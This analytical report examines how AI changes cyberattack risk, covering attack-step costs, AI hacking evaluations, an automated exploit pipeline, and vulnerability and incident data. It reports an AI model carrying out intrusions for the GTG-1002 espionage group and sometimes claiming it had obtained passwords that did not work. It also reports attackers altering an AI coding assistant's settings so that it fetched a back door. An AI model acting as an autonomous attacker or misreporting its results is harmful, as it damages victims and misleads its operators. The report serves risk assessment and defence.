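Weaponization is the clearest bottleneck. The final step's average share of the cost depends heavily on one attack, SolarWinds, an espionage operation that investigators uncovered in 2020. Without it, that share falls from 17.6% to 11%. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks. If so, the experts must have put about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds in its final step. An analyst relying on the averages would miss the step that mattered most in that operation.

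The survey also covers only attacks that succeeded, so it cannot show where other attackers gave up. Eight of the thirteen were espionage or data theft, so the averages are a weaker guide to destructive attacks. A step that takes an expert two days looks easy in the table even if a novice could never complete it.

#### What has changed since the 2025 test

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges covering the skills that limit attackers. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection but about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. The team concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more often, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

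Those scores are now out of date. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a set of expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Anthropic has measured models' progress at finding flaws, which is a large part of weaponization. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover 21 real flaws from source code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall many of the older flaws without seeing the code. Of the nine flaws that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively.

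Searching for flaws has also become much cheaper, but checking the results still takes time. Forescout, the company that tested Claude on an industrial controller, used Claude models to look for flaws in ten pieces of networking software. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026), it confirmed 99 flaws for about $1,200 to $2,300 in model costs. The work took roughly 90 hours, not counting the time spent building the system, compared with nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. About 80 of the 90 hours went on checking the results. The system found only 33 of 82 flaws that researchers already knew about.

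Google's analysts regard the cost of the best AI models and the computing power to run them as one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in several incidents in 2026, criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up AI bills that sometimes passed $100,000 in a day.

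### Where AI is likely to help most

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues used the same seven steps but did not estimate costs. They searched research papers and incident reports for uses of AI at each step, then rated the evidence on a four-level scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use.

Only the final step, actions on objectives, received the highest rating. The other steps were rated as demonstrated in the real world, although the only evidence found for some parts, such as keeping access after a restart, was in research papers. The high rating for the final step may be an artefact of reporting. The paper notes that most incident reports disclose the damage but not how the attackers reached that point, so it is hard to tell which steps AI helped with.

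Guo and colleagues expect AI to lower the barriers for attackers particularly at reconnaissance and weaponization, which are also the two most common bottlenecks in the DeepMind survey. This agreement is useful because the studies used different evidence. The DeepMind survey estimated where skilled attackers spend their resources, while Guo and colleagues looked at what AI could already do.

The two teams differ more on the later steps. Rodriguez and colleagues thought evaluators were neglecting evasion and persistence, where AI showed significant potential. But in 2026, Google found that the AI attack frameworks in current use "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Guo and colleagues found AI used for exploitation mostly in research papers, but real attackers are now using it too. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had disrupted a criminal group's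 attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

### Can AI join the steps together?

A model that can perform each step of an attack may still fail at the whole attack, because it also has to keep track of what it has learned, choose what to do next and recover from its mistakes. To test this, AISI built *The Last Ones*, a simulated corporate network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human around 20 hours.

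In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI reported six successes in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. In three of ten attempts, the newer Mythos also completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

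Each model made only ten attempts, so the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. Even three successes is a lot for a 32-step attack. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to finish three times in ten.

However, the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. The missing defences matter a great deal if AI attackers are fast but easy to detect, because a real security team might have shut them out long before step 32. The UK government also cautioned in June that tests in synthetic environments provide only limited evidence about real-world use.

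Cost is another objection. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the April results that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. This gives a gang with such an expert good reason to keep using them, but the comparison matters less to attackers who have no expert and could not recruit one.

#### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

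In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations. El lado del mal's *CTC-1002* (2025), a Spanish security blog post that misspells the group's name, quotes the report. Human operators chose the targets. Claude then found vulnerabilities, exploited them, moved through the networks, gained higher permissions and stole data, largely without human help. The group gained access to major technology companies and government agencies.

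The targets were real organisations, so the case makes up for some of what AISI's range lacks. It also shows AI working on the final step, which used to take skilled people days. But the account comes only from Anthropic, which said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. The operators also wanted to steal data, which does not require the knowledge needed to disable a service for weeks.

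#### What exploit_agent automated

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a system called exploit_agent. Investigators found it on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Two months earlier, Google had said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

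Google specifically claims that attackers managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", as quoted in NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, likewise described the automated steps as finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Some outlets, including TechRadar in *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, took the discovery more broadly to mean that AI had carried out an entire attack. Google encouraged this reading by announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

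The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and planting back doors. Google says these scripts could help after a break-in, but this does not show that AI ran them. NDTV notes that Google does not explicitly link the stolen data to any exploit the system wrote. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished its findings from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

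The narrower reading is therefore better. Exploit_agent automated the steps from weaponization to exploitation for flaws that vendors had already fixed. Its operator seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, where a break-in is unlikely to cause severe harm.

In an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, an attacker hit hundreds of organisations and probably used AI to build exploits and choose targets. TechRadar reports that the attacker went from a first foothold to administrator control of the network within minutes, which leaves defenders little time to react. It is unclear how much of that final stage AI performed.

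### Techniques that multiply reach

Most techniques have to succeed against each victim separately. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker breaks into a product or service that many organisations already trust and reaches them through it. If the initial compromise takes effort *F*, and each of *n* victims takes further effort *v*, the effort per victim is *F/n + v*. With thousands of victims, *F/n* is small even if *F* is very large, so the main limit on the attacker is *v*.

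The SolarWinds attack shows how much work can remain after a back door is installed. Russian intelligence hid one in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management software. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates, but the White House said the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the customers who may have installed the back door.

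The spies had good reason to be selective, since each extra intrusion increased their risk of discovery. But the low figure also fits the DeepMind experts' estimate that almost all the cost was in the final step. If AI agents can do that step, as they did for GTG-1002, a future attacker could exploit far more of the victims that a single compromise exposes. AI might then increase the harm from supply-chain attacks even if it didn't make the initial compromise easier.

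Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread automatically through packages on npm, a public library of code that programmers reuse in their own software. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched for passwords and access keys, then used any npm keys it found to infect other packages the programmer maintained. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages. The worm needed programmers' credentials rather than a powerful exploit. It mainly stole secrets in that first wave, so its wide reach did not cause severe harm.

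The same approach works on a smaller scale inside one company. In 2026, suspected North Korean attackers who had broken into cryptocurrency firms changed the settings of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, in the firms' shared code. Developers who then started the assistant could trigger the download of a back door, Coin Insider reports.

### Common techniques and important ones

Defenders have good reason to deal with the most common attack techniques first, though these may not be the ones that matter most. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare show that such ordinary methods can do enormous damage when they reach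 the right target.

An AI developer needs to ask how much more harm attackers could do if a technique became easier. Attackers often use stolen passwords because they are cheap and effective. A model that helps a gang steal more of them only eases a step the gang could already complete. But few attackers can write a powerful new exploit or work out which settings would destroy a compressor, so help with either could allow more people to cause severe harm.

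That argument is weaker when attackers lack time rather than skill. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal used AI agents to plan, build and run a credential-stealing campaign in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations, according to Help Net Security. The methods were familiar, but AI let one person attack on a scale that would once have taken a team. AI can therefore make a common technique more important by removing the limit on how often attackers can use it.

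Counts of AI-assisted attacks also overrepresent the attacks that defenders can detect. Fast, noisy attack frameworks leave plenty of evidence, but a patient state group that used AI to hide its activity might not appear in the data for years.

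## Vulnerabilities: which flaws allow harm at scale

Many attack techniques depend on a flaw in the target's software, but attackers use very few of the flaws that exist. Vendors and researchers disclosed about 60,000 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026. Google saw attackers exploit 141 of them, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An analyst therefore needs a way to pick out the few flaws that could lead to severe harm.

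### Single flaws, classes and other weaknesses

A single flaw is a mistake in one product. It usually has a number in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, and a hospital's technicians can use that number to look up the update they need. A vulnerability class is a group of flaws with the same kind of cause. Knowing the class is little help to the technicians, but it helps software makers prevent similar flaws.

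Memory corruption occurs when a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. It accounted for roughly 35% of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch existed, according to Google's annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Programmers can prevent most of these flaws by using a language that manages memory safely. Browser makers have spent years on protections against whole classes of flaw, and browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 cases, well down from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think the protections are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

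A flaw's class also affects how hard it is to exploit. In command injection, a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system as a command. This often gives the attacker reliable control without the intricate work needed to exploit memory corruption.

Weak configurations and stolen passwords differ from software flaws because the software may be working as its makers intended. No patch can fix them, so the owner has to change the setting or the password. Attackers used stolen credentials against Change Healthcare, which could have lost its network even if its software had been flawless. Tests of how well an AI model finds flaws in code reveal little about this kind of break-in.

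### What makes a flaw dangerous

Six properties largely determine how much harm a flaw permits. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a useful example because it was bad on all six. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages. Because of a feature added in 2013, attackers who could get text of their choice into that record could make the computer fetch and run their code.

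The table compares the six properties with the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity rating, from 0 to 10. The details of Log4Shell come from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed major cyber incidents.

| Property | Why it matters | In the CVSS base score? | Log4Shell |
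|---|---|---|---|
| Remote reach | The attacker does not need to be inside the network first | Yes | Attackers could reach it over the internet |
| User action | Victims who have to click on something may refuse | Yes | None needed |
| Privileges gained | They limit what the attacker can do next | Partly, as impact on data and service | Often broad control of the system |
| Number of systems | It caps the number of victims | No | Potentially hundreds of millions of devices |
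| Reliability of the exploit | Failed attempts waste time and alert defenders | Partly, as "attack complexity" | Very simple to exploit |
| Patch available and installed | It closes the flaw, but only where the owner installs it | No | Patch released on 10 December 2021; vulnerable copies may remain for a decade |

Analysts gave Log4Shell the maximum score of 10.0, explaining that the attack had low complexity and required neither an account nor any action by a user.

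A program with fifty users could have a flaw that also scores 10.0, because the base score measures how bad the flaw is for one affected system. Optional adjustments can account for working exploits or the importance of a particular system, but the published number is usually the base score. The base score also doesn't reflect where a system sits in a network. Devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways are exposed to the internet, have trusted access to the systems behind them and mostly cannot run the monitoring software that would catch an intruder. These devices accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

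The properties matter most in combination. A flaw in a billion phones may do limited damage if each owner has to open a file first, and a reliable exploit is little use against software that nobody runs. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for the rare code that works remotely, gains high privileges, affects widely used systems and needs no user action.

### Why Log4Shell did less harm than experts predicted

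Five days after Log4Shell became public, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit it. The head of CISA called the flaw one of the most serious she had seen in her career. Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that exploitation had occurred "at lower levels than many experts predicted", and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw.

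One likely reason is that the warnings worked. Thousands of security staff spent weekends and the December holidays finding and fixing vulnerable systems, and CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. When a flaw causes widespread alarm, a forecast of harm that assumes defenders will act as usual is likely to be too high.

The number of attempts was also a poor guide to the number of successful attacks. Much of the traffic came from security companies and researchers looking for vulnerable systems, and defenders struggled to tell them apart from criminals. Criminals who got in still had to complete the rest of the attack. Some installed cryptocurrency miners, which are profitable but rarely disastrous, while others deployed ransomware.

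Some harm may have gone unrecorded. The Board found no authoritative source of data on exploitation, and many organisations did not collect information about it. The Board could easily have missed a quiet theft of secrets, but not a long blackout, so the finding about critical infrastructure is more reliable than the one about exploitation in general.

The six properties describe how much harm a flaw permits. The actual harm also depends on how defenders respond and what attackers want, so Log4Shell doesn't show that the properties are unimportant.

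### What Google's zero-day counts measure

Google counts a vulnerability as a zero-day only if an attacker exploited it before a patch was publicly available. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* notes that some companies apply the term to any new flaw, even one that no attacker has exploited.

The difference between finding a zero-day and exploiting one matters when people discuss AI. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that in 2025 researchers at Berkeley used AI models to find 15 zero-days in open-source software, and that Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Google's count of exploited zero-days would include those flaws only if attackers had also used them.

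Using its own definition, Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These counts are minimums because they include only cases that someone detected and disclosed. They can also rise later, as the 2024 count did from 75 to 78.

Google published newer figures on 30 September in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month between January and August 2026. (TechRadar gives these figures as "at least" eight and 11, but 90 zero-days in a year works out at 7.5 a month, so they must be averages.)

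August 2026 had 22 zero-days, but one bad month is weak evidence of a trend. If the average for all eight months was 11, the other seven averaged between nine and ten, not much above the 2025 level. Google also warns that monthly counts can swing with vendors' disclosure schedules and attackers' campaigns, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

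The rise in n-days is clearer. Google's count of all exploited vulnerabilities, including zero-days, rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn newly patched flaws into exploits more quickly.

### Whether zero-days or n-days do more damage

Zero-days still made up about 60% of the exploited flaws in 2026, but this figure doesn't measure their share of the harm, because Google counts flaws rather than victims. A flaw that spies used against three embassies counts the same as one that criminals used against three thousand companies.

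A zero-day's main strength is that it works against a hardened target whose owner has installed every update. That makes it valuable, and whoever holds it has a reason to use it sparingly, since the vendor can fix the flaw once someone notices an attack. Many zero-days are tools for targeted spying. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. They linked nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money, and only two of those nine to operations that reportedly ended in ransomware.

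N-days fail against hardened targets, but many attackers can use them at once. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, before either worm appeared. Two of the most expensive cyberattacks in history therefore worked without a zero-day, because enough computers had not been updated.

Criminals can still use a zero-day on a large scale. In August 2025 or earlier, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations, weeks before a patch was available. They then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. Even careful customers had no update to install, so the attackers' reach depended on how many organisations used the product and left it exposed.

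For a threat model of severe harm, n-days are the better starting assumption when there are many targets and they are slow to patch. Zero-days matter more when the target is well defended, or when an attacker wants to hit many organisations before any can react.

### From discovery to an installed patch

Log4Shell had been in Log4j for more than eight years when an engineer at Alibaba reported it on 24 November 2021. The volunteers who maintain Log4j added a fix to its public source code on 5 December. On 9 December, before they had released an update with the fix, a Chinese security company posted a partly hidden screenshot of an exploit on WeChat. The maintainers released the update the next day, earlier than planned.

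The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to assume that someone had worked out the flaw from the unreleased fix, but could not confirm this. Any patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, which is why exploit_agent compared the code before and after each update.

Comparing software versions from before and after an update used to be slow. Attackers now use AI to do it, and the AI has far less to read than it would when searching for unknown flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

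#### How the time to exploit has changed

Attackers were getting faster before AI could do much to help them. Information Security Buzz reports that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, according to the security firm Mandiant. The five-day average must leave some cases out or measure something else, because it doesn't fit other Mandiant data. CPO Magazine reports from that data that attackers exploited 12% of n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. If the other 44% took longer than a month, the average for all n-days must have been at least 13 days. Both sets of figures still show attackers speeding up.

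A case from 2026 shows how quickly attacks can follow the disclosure of a flaw. In August, security software vendors and independent researchers had working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, within a day of disclosure, Rediff reports. An attacker who combined the flaws could run commands on a PaperCut server without logging in. A campaign against hundreds of organisations began four days after disclosure.

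In the other case, an AI research agent built by the company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. These attackers did not have to find the flaw themselves, because a defensive project had found it and they learned of it from the public disclosure. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend.

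#### What a few days are worth

The number of servers an attacker can compromise depends heavily on when the attack happens. Suppose that *N* servers run a program, a share *e* of them is reachable from the internet, a share *u* of those is still unpatched at the time of the attack, and the exploit works with probability *r*. An attacker who tries every reachable server can expect to compromise *N × e × u × r* servers.

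In a hypothetical example, an attacker can reach half of 10,000 servers with an exploit that works 80% of the time. If 60% of the servers still lack the patch on day four, an attack that day compromises about 2,400. If only 10% lack it on day 30, the same attack compromises 400. Attacking 26 days earlier can therefore compromise six times as many servers with the same exploit.

AI can help defenders find a flaw and write and test the fix, but installing the fix is harder to speed up. A system's owner has to know where the affected software is, check that the update will not break anything and perhaps take a service offline. With Log4j, nobody had a complete list of the products that contained it, and its maintainers issued four updates in 18 days as researchers found further flaws.

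Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. When Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler devices in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised customers to check for a break-in before they updated.

### Finding a flaw and writing an exploit

To find a flaw, a researcher has to show that a program can do something its makers did not intend, which may be no more than a crash. To write an exploit, someone has to turn that crash into control of the program, get past the operating system's protections and make the exploit work on computers with different software versions and settings. Several phone attacks discovered in 2025 had to exploit three or more vulnerabilities in sequence, and an error at any step would have made the whole attack fail.

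A model can therefore be good at one task and poor at the other, as frontier models were until 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, released patches in October 2026. TechRadar reports that the exploits were probably AI-made and did not work. Defenders wasted time checking them.

Defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they understand it, while an attacker also needs an exploit. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at writing exploits should therefore help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders use it. This advantage shrinks as models get better at writing exploits. It was never large for flaws like command injection, including the BeyondTrust flaw, because an attacker who understands the mistake needs little more to exploit it.

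### Does AI discovery favour defenders?

Optimists argue that software contains a limited number of serious flaws, which its makers can search for before release. In the post *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google Cloud executive deSouza (2026) expects that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever. Defenders can also get the best tools first. Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in long-established software, and Anthropic initially restricted it to selected companies and government bodies. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, trusted defenders use the company's models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

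The zero-day figures fit this view fairly well. If AI discovery had helped attackers more than defenders, we would expect zero-days to have risen sharply, but so far they have risen modestly at most. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that models may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or that attackers may be finding them and keeping them hidden, which he considers less likely. The count would also stay low if defenders were finding and fixing the same flaws first, and the available data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

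Pessimists point to the time it takes to act on the flaws AI finds. Monthly disclosures more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740. Google classed only about 3% of the August disclosures as high-risk, but that was 350 flaws, up from 131 in January. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. The difference may reflect where researchers point their AI tools more than what the tools are good at, but the flaws still need to be fixed.

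Defenders show little sign of having spare capacity. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell on its own networks, roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. Forescout's researchers spent most of their time checking flaws that AI had reported, before any patching had begun. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI can transform defence, but acknowledges that the best results in AI-assisted monitoring and repair still come mostly from controlled or pilot settings. It warns of "severe vulnerability" until organisations have those defences in place.

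AI also adds to the software that needs fixing. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. Researchers disclosed over 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, although attackers are known to have exploited only a handful.

Giving defenders early access to a model may help less than it seems. In the survey by Halstead and Righetti, the median expert thought that giving vetted defenders access four months early would reduce the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model openly to everyone at once. But several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. A vendor might write a patch in that time, but a hospital or waterworks might not have installed it.

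The answer probably differs by type of software. When AI finds flaws in large cloud services, the providers often fix them directly on their own servers. Customers then have nothing to install, and attackers have little time to use the patch as a guide, so AI discovery should favour defenders. But publishing a flaw in a small water utility's old controllers may help attackers far more than it helps the utility, especially if the manufacturer no longer issues fixes.

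## What industry lists and incident data measure

Security organisations regularly publish lists and reports on the flaws and techniques attackers use, so AI developers do not have to work these out from scratch. The two that the Frontier Model Forum recommends, the OWASP Top 10 and M-Trends, do not rank attacks by the damage they do, so the top entry is not necessarily the biggest risk.

### The OWASP Top 10

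OWASP, a software security non-profit, compiles *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* mainly from test results. For the eighth edition (2025), twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones supplied results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, OWASP calculates the share of applications in which testers found it at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four.

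OWASP groups related weaknesses into categories. It ranks the categories by combining how common their weaknesses are with average scores for how easy those weaknesses are to exploit and how much technical damage they allow. The scores come from the CVSS ratings of publicly listed flaws.

Eight of the ten places on the OWASP list come from the data. OWASP fills the other two from a survey of practitioners, because developing a reliable test for a new kind of weakness and running it on many applications can take years. The survey had 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

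Broken access control, where an application lets users see or do things without permission, came first in 2025. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had a weakness of this kind. Security misconfiguration came second, at 3.00%, and software supply chain failures came third. Cryptographic failures ranked fourth, even though they were slightly more common than broken access control, at 3.80%.

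In OWASP's data, supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences of any category, so a ranking by occurrences alone would have put them last. But they had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact, and practitioners overwhelmingly voted them a top concern. OWASP believes they are rare in the data because they are hard to test for.

The OWASP Top 10 describes web applications that someone has tested, whether or not anyone has attacked them. It does not cover the controllers in a waterworks. None of its ten categories is devoted to memory corruption, which causes many of the zero-days that Google counts. The test results also don't record what each application is used for, so they can't show how much harm a flaw in it could do.

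### M-Trends

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Its statistics cover targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025. For each intrusion, Mandiant tries to establish how the attackers first got in.

Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which an attacker talks a victim into giving access, rose to second place with 11%. Prior compromise, in which one group uses access that another group has gained, accounted for 10% and stolen credentials for 9%. Email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6%.

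The order differs for ransomware, where prior compromise was the most common way in, at 30%, twice its share in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes how one criminal group gets into a network by a simple method, such as a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another group that deploys the ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection.

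Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups, the services that manage users' identities and the software that runs virtual servers. A victim that loses all three may have to rebuild its systems, which makes the attack more severe by prolonging the outage.

The cases in M-Trends come from organisations that discovered an intrusion, or heard about it from someone else, and hired Mandiant to investigate. High-tech companies made up 17% of the cases and financial companies 14.6%. A small water utility is much less likely than these companies to hire a specialist investigator, so M-Trends probably underrepresents some of the most exposed targets.

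### The CWE Top 25, KEV and EPSS

MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. Its annual CWE Top 25 ranks them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes how the organisation scored them using 39,080 flaws published between June 2024 and June 2025:

*score = F × S × 100*

Here *F* is the number of flaws that a kind of mistake caused, rescaled so that the most common kind gets 1 and the rarest gets 0. *S* is the average CVSS score of those flaws, rescaled the same way.

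Suppose the most common mistake caused 5,001 flaws and the rarest caused one. A mistake that caused 51 flaws has an *F* of 0.01, so it scores only 1 out of 100 even if its flaws have the highest possible severity. The most common mistake scores 50 if its severity is halfway up the scale. The rarest mistake scores zero, however severe its consequences. MITRE intends this because it believes a list for developers should not highlight mistakes they seldom make. This choice is sensible for training programmers, but it makes the list a poor guide to rare disasters.

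CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists individual flaws that attackers have used. MITRE's *“2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses” List Now Available* (2025) notes that CISA recommends using the catalogue to decide what to fix first. An entry is much better evidence of danger than a high CVSS score, because some attacker has already found the flaw worth using. However, like Google's zero-day figures, the catalogue counts flaws rather than victims.

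The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs it and updates the scores daily. The scores help a hospital decide what to patch this week, but they don't measure how much harm an exploit would do. A 90% chance of exploitation could mean thousands of nuisance infections or one wrecked pipeline. EPSS also cannot score undisclosed flaws, and because its model is trained on past exploitation, it may be slow to reflect a sudden change in what attackers can do.

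### Verizon's breach data

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), from the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon gathers cases from nearly a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers.

Exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way into victims' systems in Verizon's report, at 31%, while credential abuse fell to 13%. These shares exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse of their access. Exploitation had never before ranked first in the report's 19-year history, although it had led Mandiant's figures for six years. The two reports differ even more on ransomware, which featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. The reports define their cases differently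 and cover different victims, so neither percentage is the share of all cyberattacks that involve ransomware.

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A worm that wiped every computer in a hospital without disclosing any data would be an incident but not a breach, so it would not affect the headline percentages.

| Source | What it counts | Origin of the data | Newest edition | Factor it mainly informs |
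|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Web applications with each type of weakness, adjusted for severity and a survey | Security testers and practitioners | 2025 | Vulnerability |
| CWE Top 25 | Published flaws caused by each kind of mistake, weighted by severity | Public CVE records | 2025 | Vulnerability |
| KEV | Individual flaws that attackers have used | CISA | Updated continually | Vulnerability |
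| EPSS | Estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days | Statistical model of past exploitation | Updated daily | Vulnerability |
| M-Trends | Intrusions, by how attackers got in and what they did | Mandiant's investigations | 2026, on attacks in 2025 | Technique |
| DBIR | Incidents and breaches, by method and industry | Nearly 100 contributors | 2026, on incidents to October 2025 | Technique and target |

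### Common attacks and severe attacks

None of these sources ranks anything by total loss. Where they measure severity, they use technical scores or typical cases. For example, the median ransom in the 2026 DBIR was $139,875, and more than 7,000 payments of that size would be needed to reach $1 billion. The attack on Change Healthcare cost billions, but in a breach count it is one case, the same as the theft of a small shop's customer list.

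Suppose an analyst knows how many times a year attackers use each of three techniques, how likely each attack is to cause severe harm, and the average loss when it does. Multiplying these numbers for each technique gives its expected severe loss per year. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Technique | Attacks per year | Chance that an attack causes severe harm | Average loss if it does | Expected severe loss per year |
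|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Database injection on websites | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $3 million |
| Supply-chain compromise | 50 | 1 in 500 | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Stolen passwords are the most frequent of the three attack types, followed by database injection and then supply-chain compromise. Supply-chain compromise ranks first by expected severe loss, with stolen passwords second and database injection third. Stolen passwords rank second because attacks using them are so common that even a tiny chance of severe loss from each one adds up.

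Incident data can supply the first column of numbers but are much less help with the second. In the example, attackers carry out 500 supply-chain compromises in ten years, each with a 1 in 500 chance of severe harm. We would expect one severe case, but there is about a 37% chance of seeing none. If the true chance of severe harm were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would fall to $100 million a year, which would put supply-chain compromise below stolen passwords. The chance of a decade without a severe case would rise to about 90%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate, but not by enough to settle the ranking.

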